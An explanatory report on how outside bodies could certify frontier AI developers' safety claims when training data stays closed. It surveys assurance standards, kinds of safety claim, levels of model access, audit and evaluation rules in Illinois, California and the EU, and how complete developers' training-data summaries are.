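# Certifying frontier AI developers' safety practices without access to training data

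## What a safety certificate for an AI developer would cover

A safety certificate for an AI developer is a formal statement by an outside body that it has checked a stated safety claim or requirement and found it met. The developers covered here make frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks are still mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of them legal duties.

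Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows its policy. Much of what a model can do, harmful or not, comes from its training data, which developers almost never let outside checkers see. How much this matters to a certifier depends on the claim it is checking. Some safety claims have little to do with the data, but one common type is entirely about the data.

### The vocabulary of checking

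Most of the terms come from product standards and accountancy. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The standard ISO/IEC 17000 formally defines it as "third-party attestation", and IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains that it extends to products, processes, systems and persons. A company can therefore hold a genuine certificate for the way it manages its work even if its products have not been certified.

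Accreditation means that a higher body approves and supervises the certifiers. It is not compulsory, and ISO itself does not certify anyone, so a reader of any certificate has to check who issued it and who, if anyone, supervises the issuer.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An audit is a systematic check of claims and practices against stated criteria, and can involve both verification and evaluation. AI audits rely on evidence that the public cannot see.

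A certificate also has a level of assurance, which is how confident the checker is entitled to be. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work on matters other than historical accounts, has two grades. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner lowers the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything turned up to suggest a material misstatement. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from a British accountants' institute, gives the sample wording "in our opinion" for reasonable assurance and "nothing came to our attention" for limited assurance. Neither grade is absolute, because the risk of error never falls to zero.

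The phrase "nothing came to our attention" deserves some suspicion when evidence is closed to the auditor, because an auditor who has looked at very little can truthfully say it. The IAASB standard partly guards against this. It requires limited assurance to raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. If the auditor cannot reach the agreed level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must disclaim any conclusion or withdraw.

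The standard also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which an auditor checks someone else's measurement, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. For example, an auditor could check a developer's count of the hazardous documents in its data, or count the documents itself. A developer that doesn't give auditors access to its data rules out a direct engagement and makes an attestation engagement much harder.

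### How a developer makes a model

A model of this type is a neural network. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. Training software repeatedly gives the network examples, compares its output with the target and automatically adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer tries to make the model useful and well behaved. Closed developers publish little about either stage, so the clearest descriptions come from the few groups that release everything. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly small, fully open model and lists six training steps: pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, direct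 preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

"Training data" means something different at almost every step:

- In pretraining it is bulk text. Instella-MoE's developers used 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code from open collections.
- In mid-training it is a smaller, curated selection, in this case of scientific and reasoning material. Long-context extension then trains the model to handle longer inputs.
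- In supervised fine-tuning it is model answers to imitate, and in preference optimisation it is pairs of answers with a mark for the better one.
- In reinforcement learning the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring them, and the model's own attempts become the material from which it learns. Much of this data does not exist until training is under way.

The boundaries between training stages are also shifting. The pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six fully open models, included about 10 trillion synthetic (machine-generated) tokens. Its developers also added records of models carrying out multi-step tasks, and did so well before post-training, the stage where such records would otherwise enter. Post-training has also become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and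 from extra computing power at the time of use. A developer's statement about its pretraining data therefore covers a large part, but not all, of what the model learned from.

### Why the data stays closed

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* notes that most open-weight releases do not disclose their pretraining data or document it only partly. Developers have several reasons for this, and these reasons do not all apply to the same people.

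Trade secrecy is the obvious reason for a developer to withhold training data from a certifier. Much of a company's know-how lies in how it selects, cleans and mixes its data. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) accept that full disclosure would risk giving competitors methods to copy. They add that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Trade secrecy mostly limits private auditors, who see only what their contract with the developer allows. A regulator with a statutory power to demand records can usually override it, and its officials must in return keep the information confidential.

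Copyright disputes also give developers a strong motive to refuse an auditor. A developer facing lawsuits over what it copied has good reason to keep an itemised list of its sources out of anyone else's files, where a claimant might obtain it through a court. This risk is generally a weak defence against a regulator that can compel disclosure, though a company may well fight over how much it has to hand over.

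Text from the open web is full of names, addresses and private histories, and data protection law restricts who may examine them and for what purpose. A public authority acting within its legal task normally has a lawful ground for doing so, but a private auditor has to establish one through contracts and safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure could help adversaries as well as competitors. The problem is most serious for filtering, because the documents a developer removed as too dangerous would be among the best evidence that its filter worked, but a collection of them is itself dangerous. A regulator's legal powers don't make that collection safer to hold, so an inspector would probably have to read it on site or not at all.

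A statute also can't do much about the volume of training data. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Counting a token as three quarters of a word, one person reading at an ordinary speed without sleep would need more than 100,000 years to read them all. People can therefore only "see the data" by running searches over it or reading samples.

These reasons are real, but a developer can also use them as an excuse to withhold information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Brundage and colleagues grant that public reports on outside assessments should omit some details, but find that such reasons fall far short of explaining the gaps in those reports.

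### Four kinds of safety claim

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model and wants a certificate for four statements. Each is the kind of statement that companies make or that outsiders want them to make.

1. A process claim: the company followed its safety framework before it released the model.
2. A behaviour claim: the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons above a stated threshold.
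3. A training claim: the company filtered hazardous biology documents out of the data before pretraining.
4. An identity claim: the model that customers use is the one that the certifier tested.

The process claim is that the company followed its own framework. The evidence is in release checklists, records of decisions, logs of who raised which concern, and interviews with staff, and a certifier can examine all of it without access to the training data. The weak point is using the company's framework as the criterion, because confirming that a company kept a vague promise provides little assurance. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' claims about how well their safeguards work are often vague.

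A certifier has to test the model to settle the behaviour claim. This claim already matters in practice, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The claim is also ambiguous. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it doesn't know the answer, because it has learned to refuse, or because a separate filter blocks the reply. What someone could get from the model by stealing its weights or getting around its refusals depends on which of these is true, so the certificate has to specify which version the certifier tested. Knowing the training data would help the certifier guess what the model may have learned and where to probe, but the certifier still has to judge the claim by what the model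 does.

The behaviour claim is of little use without the identity claim, because the model on sale may not be the one the certifier tested. Developers update models constantly, and Brundage and colleagues report providers swapping in weaker or compressed versions under heavy load without telling anyone. One check they propose uses a statistical signature, which is a pattern in the outputs that the certifier records during testing and looks for again in the product on sale. Comparing the weight files would be more direct, and neither check requires access to the training data.

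The remaining claim, about training, concerns the data itself, so testing the finished model can at best give indirect evidence about it. A model can pass every behavioural test even though the claim is false, for instance because it refuses well. It can also fail those tests even though the claim is true, because it learned the same biology from documents the filter missed or from a later stage of training.

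The claim "The company filtered hazardous documents out" can be read in two ways. It may mean only that the company ran a filter, which is close to a process claim that code and logs might support. Or it may mean that few or no hazardous documents remained afterwards. A worried outsider wants to know the latter, but nobody can confirm it without some kind of look at the data. Charnock and colleagues don't assume that filters catch everything, since the items they say a developer could disclose to evaluators include an estimate of how much dual-use material (useful for both legitimate and harmful work) got past the filters. Even if the dataset is clean, the certifier also needs a reason to believe that the model was trained on that dataset and not another.

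Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits and give a sample conclusion for each, none of which concerns the contents of a pretraining dataset. At the lowest level, the auditors find no evidence, after three weeks of access, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is a negative claim about behaviour. At the next level, they confirm that the company followed its own release procedure. The sample closest to a claim about pretraining data is a finding that a company respected agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities. It appears at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 to be infeasible with existing technology.

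### What the checker gets to see

What a checker can do with a model depends on the depth of access. The usual names for the levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version that most later writers adapt.

Black-box access lets a checker send inputs to the model and read the outputs, for example to ask it a set of biology questions and mark the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to words it did not choose. The checker can use these to estimate how close the model came to giving a dangerous answer. White-box access gives the checker the full weights and internal activity, and lets them retrain the model slightly to see whether a dormant capability returns.

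Outside-the-box access is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. It covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model: source code, documentation, internal test results, records and training data. It lets a checker search the pretraining data for documents that the filter should have caught, but it does not by itself let the checker query the model.

The process claim and the training claim both depend on outside-the-box access. The process claim requires access to the developer's records and staff, which a developer can easily grant while refusing access to its training data. Access to the training data can also be partial. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure, from a list of excluded topics and sources, through figures on how much of the dataset is dual-use, to controlled querying of the dataset itself.

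Papers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, Charnock and colleagues allow fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, and Brundage and colleagues list it in one table as outside the box. That table also lists training data as outside the box, but their glossary puts it under white-box access. An auditor who reports "white-box access" may therefore have examined every weight in the model but no training documents, which is a good reason for a certificate to list what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues write that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, so that list would be short at present.

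## What current laws require to be checked, and what the checker may see

How much an outside auditor can see now depends partly on legislation. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and in August the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. California chose voluntary audits. To interpret the results under each regime, a reader needs to know who does the checking, what they check, what access they get, what the developer must publish, and what legal effect a good result has. Few of these texts mention training data, so access to it may depend on how broadly their general wording on access might be read.

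### Disclosure laws with no auditor

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety information about their frontier models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups them with laws under which developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or hand over their training data, and no independent body has to compare the published documents with what the developers did.

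According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, one version of SB 53 would have required an annual independent audit of whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary, and the results would have gone to the state's Attorney General. The legislature passed the law without that requirement.

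### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois kept the third-party audit requirement in its law, SB 315, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds very similar to the California and New York laws in most other respects. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

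The required audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks and developers' statements about them, so it doesn't extend to the duty to report serious incidents, which is in another section. The auditor mostly checks the process claim, that the company followed its own framework, and doesn't have to test the model. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the Act sets no minimum for their involvement. The Act also does little to support the identity claim, because the framework only has to explain how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

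The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but needs no state licence or accreditation. The Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and determine whether the developer "substantially complied". It doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so the amount of work involved could vary considerably.

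The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the Act. The Act does not list training data among these materials, and mentions it only in the definition of a foundation model, which is "trained on a broad data set".

Whether the general wording covers the training data probably depends on what the developer has promised in its framework. If it has promised only to test models for biological capabilities, an auditor can check that from test records and minutes, and the developer can plausibly refuse to open the dataset. If it has promised to filter out hazardous biology documents before pretraining, filtering is part of complying with the framework, so the auditor would have a fair argument for seeing the filter's code and logs, and perhaps for searching a sample of the data. This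 gives developers an incentive to make fewer specific promises about their data, because such promises give auditors grounds to ask for it.

The Illinois Act has no procedure for settling a dispute over what is necessary, and its list of penalties does not include refusing an auditor access as a separate offence. The Attorney General could still argue that an audit without the required access does not meet the Act's requirements.

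A developer may also impose security conditions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read material on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These conditions could make it easier to show an auditor hazardous training data, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to show later how they reached a conclusion.

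Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The full report must describe the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor looked at any training data, unless the developer has grounds to redact that passage. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as the reasons for them allow.

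No provision entitles a state body to the unredacted report. The developer must keep a copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but it sends the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Those offices can also request access to the report, again "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators evidently expected them to receive some. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit.

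A good audit mainly serves as evidence that the company has met its duties, and it could support a defence that a disputed safety statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It does not give the company a licence or immunity. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

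### California: optional verifiers and registered auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, which opposed an audit bill, wrote in a letter that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures and no adequate rules for auditors' conduct. These groups had an interest in making that argument, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quotes the letter, largely accepted it. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for who may conduct them and to what standard. California enacted two laws in September 2026 that start to build one.

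The first creates a class of approved checkers called independent verification organisations. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set application requirements, criteria and suspension procedures for them by 1 January 2028. The process is close to accreditation, since the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. The criteria refer to a model "in operation", which suits claims about a model's behaviour better than claims about how the developer trained it.

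Developers do not have to use any of these organisations. The law gives the organisations no right of access, does not mention training data and does not require anyone to publish the result of an assessment. They report each year on their standards, methods and funding, so the public will learn more about the organisations than about their findings. The agency must state that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

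If someone later sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place under these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The bill originally offered certified developers much more protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version made certification an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. A developer whose model was certified at the time of the injury could have defeated such a claim even if it had been careless, though not a claim of intentional misconduct. The committee objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

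The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a weaker defence by May 2025. Certified developers would be presumed to have exercised reasonable care, but an injured person could try to prove otherwise. The final law doesn't include this presumption either. That seems safer while auditors see so little, because a court can now ask what the auditor examined when deciding how much weight to give the audit. Under the original bill, a certificate based on thin evidence would have protected the developer as much as one based on a thorough audit.

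The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. It requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of a model's capabilities may well fall outside the definition. Registration is weaker than accreditation, because auditors mainly have to describe themselves, their standards and their methods, and the state does not endorse them. Auditors may not audit their own work, and they must keep documents supporting their conclusions for ten years.

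AB 1405 gives auditors no right to see anything, but their reports must describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to them. An auditor who checked a claim about training without seeing the dataset would presumably have to say so. The report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional reporting standards instead, provided they cover the same subject matter.

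### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In mid-2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal for compulsory audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework was adequate, which the Illinois audit does not have to do. It would get timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer cases for enforcement. The records might include training data, though the committee's summary doesn't mention it.

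The same analysis quotes a proposal for compulsory independent evaluation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Evaluators would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards (which describe a model and its testing), access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The proposal does not include access to training data, even though Anthropic argues for binding oversight.

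On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, so a favourable audit under it has no legal effect of its own. Press accounts of its terms mention no right for auditors to see training data.

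### The European Union: the regulator evaluates

Illinois relies on a private auditor hired by the developer. In the EU, the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for checking compliance, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance.

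An annex to the Act requires that documentation to describe the type and origin of the training data and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. The Commission can therefore obtain the developer's own account of the filter in the training claim. Article 101 allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

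The Commission may also evaluate the model under Article 92, which applies from 2 August 2026 and is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It may do so when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another, and ordinary customers use one to reach a model.

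The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detail. Its list of possible access includes:

- APIs and "internal access";
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure used for hosting the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction.

The list does not include training data, but it is open-ended, and access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". Some employees can presumably search the training data, so the Commission could argue that its experts should be able to do the same. A developer would reply that the power concerns access to the model, and that training data is not part of the model. The reference to infrastructure supports the developer's reading, because it covers the machines that host the model and does not mention those that trained it.

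Other parts of the AI Act also support the developer's argument. For high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to training, validation and testing datasets, within limits. An annex does the same for notified bodies, the private organisations that assess some of these products before sale. The legislators explicitly granted access to data in these provisions but not in Article 92. The Commission would probably do better to request a frontier model's dataset as further information under Article 91, though a developer could contest whether the full dataset was necessary.

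Access is much stronger for checking claims about behaviour. Developers may not impose technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation, and the European Commission can make them switch off logging that would reveal what its evaluators did. Without those logs, it is harder for a company to study the tests and prepare a model for them. Illinois, by contrast, lets the developer set conditions for the auditor. The Commission must still protect business secrets and check that an expert is independent, including by looking at any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

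An evaluation under Article 92 does not produce a certificate, and the article does not require a public report. If the Commission has opened proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it closes them by a formal decision, which it can reopen if the information behind it proves incomplete or misleading. Even before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

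### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the chapter must send the AI Office a model report that covers its risk assessments, safeguards and reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable.

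Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exemption may be hard to avoid while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the check where outside expertise is hardest to find. A developer that relies on either exemption must justify this in the model report.

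The chapter deals with training data more directly than the American laws. It lists filtering as a possible safeguard and requires the model report to include a high-level description of the training data. It also lists "relevant training data" among the information that evaluation teams should receive where appropriate. An evaluator who wanted to check the training claim could cite that phrase, but the developer first judges what is relevant and appropriate. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so much of the evidence may stay between the developer, its evaluators and the AI Office.

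### The regimes compared

| Regime | What is checked | By whom | Access | What is published | Effect of a good result | Training data named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | No outside check required | Nobody independent | None | The developer's own safety disclosures | None, as there is no audit | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework section | Private auditor, paid by the developer | "Reasonably necessary" materials, under security conditions | Summary and redacted report | Evidence of compliance; no immunity | Only in a definition |
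| California SB 813 | Risks of a model, if the developer volunteers | State-designated organisation | By agreement | The organisation's methods; results need not be | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit | No |
| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditor | By agreement; gaps must be reported | Registry details; audit report need not be | No state endorsement | No |
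| Great American AI Act (draft) | Compliance and adequacy of the framework | Federally licensed verifier | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Aggregate findings | None unless enacted | Not in the committee's summary |
| White House accord | Internal controls | External auditor | No terms reported | No terms reported | None in law | Not in press accounts |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Compliance and systemic risks | Commission or its experts | Documents; the model, up to employee level | No public report required by Article 92 | No certificate; any proceedings close | In the documentation, not in the list of access types |
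| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks and safeguards | External evaluators, with exemptions; AI Office reads the report | As appropriate to the evaluation | Summaries, where needed | Helps show compliance with the AI Act | Yes, as a description and "where appropriate" for evaluators |

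## The case for relying on guides, fact sheets and declarations

The cheapest way to certify a developer is to have it answer a standard set of questions about its model and sign the answers. An outside body then checks that the answers are complete, consistent and in line with the rules. Nobody outside the company handles the training data. Because every developer answers the same questions, a regulator can compare the answers, and if one turns out to be false, the regulator can base a penalty on the signed statement.

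A strong argument for relying on these documents is that they cost developers little to produce. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration behind a Polish-language model, completed the EU's summary of training content before some much larger companies had published theirs. Developers write many of these documents anyway. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a published system card or model card counts as the transparency report that Illinois requires if it includes the necessary items.

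### What a compliance guide does

Legislators tend to state duties broadly because they can't foresee every product. A compliance guide breaks a broad duty into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. For example, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an impact assessment for any processing of personal data "likely to result in a high risk" to people. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities published guidelines listing nine warning signs, such as sensitive data or vulnerable people. Under the guidelines, two of these signs usually make an assessment necessary, so a company and an inspector can apply the same test even if they disagree about what "high risk" means.

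Those guidelines are not binding. A company may depart from them, though it should record its reasons, and a court applies the law itself. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules is also not binding, but it describes a stronger mechanism called a presumption of conformity. If a manufacturer follows an officially listed technical standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements covered by that standard unless they can show otherwise. A safe harbour protects a company that follows specified steps. Under American children's privacy rules, for instance, a website operator is treated as compliant if it follows guidelines that the Federal Trade Commission has approved.

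The EU Code of Practice carries more weight than ordinary advice because the European Commission promises in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories will have less paperwork than if they proved compliance in other ways. Under the AI Act, however, only companies that follow harmonised standards get the formal presumption of conformity.

The European Commission's guide *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the Code's commitments, the duty to decide who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It gives priorities and a detailed checklist for four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance). An inspector can use the checklist to ask who holds each role and what staff, money and computing power they have. A company could still fill all four roles with people nobody listens to, and the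 checklist alone wouldn't reveal it.

### From supplier's declarations to system cards

In product safety, a supplier's declaration of conformity is a document in which the supplier gives written assurance that its product meets stated requirements, usually on the basis of its own tests. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, proposed a version for AI services. They worked at IBM, and their sheet has five groups of questions:

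- Purpose: what is the service for, and how should customers use its output?
- Basic performance: which datasets did the supplier test it on, how, and with what results?
- Safety: does the supplier know of biases or other risks, and how does the service cope with unfamiliar data?
- Security: did the supplier check whether the service withstands deliberate attacks?
- Lineage: which data, settings and versions produced the service, and when did the supplier last update it?

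The supplier can add test results to the sheet later but can't delete any, and has to issue a new version whenever it changes the service. The supplier may keep some details secret for competitive reasons. For example, a company selling fraud detection could withhold its algorithm, but should still name the general type of algorithm and provide sample outputs with explanations.

Arnold and colleagues argued that sufficiently precise test specifications could avoid "the onerous requirement of third-party testing", because customers could reproduce the results. They also warned that compulsory outside checks might stifle a young industry. However, they noted that American law does not let makers of children's products rely on their own tests, and they expected that third-party certification might eventually suit AI services with the highest stakes. By that reasoning, a model that might help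 someone make a biological weapon should also be tested by a third party.

Model cards, which other researchers proposed soon afterwards, describe a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs under different conditions. System cards usually also cover the safeguards around a model and, for frontier models, tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers largely decide what goes into these cards, so they are harder to compare than documents that follow a fixed form.

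### What the EU forms ask for

One of the EU's two forms, the Model Documentation Form, is part of the Code's transparency chapter and is mostly for regulators and companies that build on the model. It covers the model's identity, architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training process, computing power and energy use. It also covers the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained and processed it, and any steps to detect unsuitable sources or bias. Some answers go to the AI Office or national authorities only on request, so a developer can be more candid in the form than in public.

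The second form is public and compulsory, even for developers of open models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training. It also limits what developers have to reveal.

| Part of the summary | What the developer enters | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model name and version, any model it builds on, release date, types of content, languages, latest collection date, and one of three size ranges for each medium, such as text | Exact size and the mix of sources |
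| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of the public data in that medium; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which media | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content (fewer for small firms) | Other domains and individual pages |
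| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other services, and a general description of those services | Amounts and contents |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Amounts and contents |
| Other sources | A narrative description, for example of material from offline sources | Anything more specific |
| Data processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of the filters, and selection for other purposes |

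The size ranges are very broad. The top range for text, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, would include both the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens and a model trained on ten times as many. The figure also describes the data after processing, so readers can't tell how much the developer removed.

For the example training claim, the main gap is in the last row. The template covers how the developer removed content that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist material, but most hazardous biology documents are probably lawful scientific papers. A developer could therefore complete every compulsory field without mentioning a biology filter. This gap is understandable because the form was designed largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it makes the summary a poor basis for a safety certificate.

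### What chemical safety data sheets do about secrets

Chemical suppliers have long had to warn people about a product's hazards without publishing its formula. A safety data sheet covers hazards, first aid and safe handling in sixteen sections, set in a standard order. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets a supplier withhold an ingredient's identity or exact concentration as a trade secret, but the supplier must state on the sheet that it has done so and still disclose the ingredient's properties and effects.

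In a medical emergency, the rule also requires the supplier to reveal the secret to the treating clinician at once if the information is necessary for treatment. Any confidentiality agreement can be signed later. At other times, health professionals, exposed workers and their representatives can ask in writing if they explain the health need and agree to keep the information confidential. A supplier that refuses must give written reasons within 30 days, and the requester can take the dispute to OSHA.

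The EU's public summary has no comparable procedure for safety. The Commission only recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. An AI version of the chemical rule could let a developer keep its dataset secret but require it to disclose the relevant parts to a named authority after a serious incident, or when a certifier gives a specific reason for needing them.

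A toxicologist who knows a chemical's ingredients can often look up their effects on the body. No equivalent reference exists for predicting what a model will be able to do from the mix of documents it was trained on, so the hazard section of an AI data sheet would have to come mostly from tests of the finished model.

### How complete the documents are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, 20 of which concern data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon scored in the middle. Training data was among the least transparent topics.

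The average was 58 a year earlier, but much of the fall may reflect stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and tightened the criteria for several others. Disclosure also got worse in some cases. AI21 Labs, one of the top three companies, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) grade the EU training summaries in a more recent project, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, which divides the template into 242 checks. An evaluator marks each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and weighted averages, in which important answers count for more, become letter grades for transparency and usefulness. In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, and none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. One was a data summary for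 Microsoft's Phi-4, which got a D and an F. Its answer to whether public data had gone into training was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The EU has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The Swiss AI Initiative's open model Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+. The lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none.

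These grades are a little harsh as a measure of legal compliance because the method treats optional fields as compulsory. A second evaluator checked the first one's marks instead of scoring independently, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence of reliability. Still, some gaps are hard to excuse. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version.

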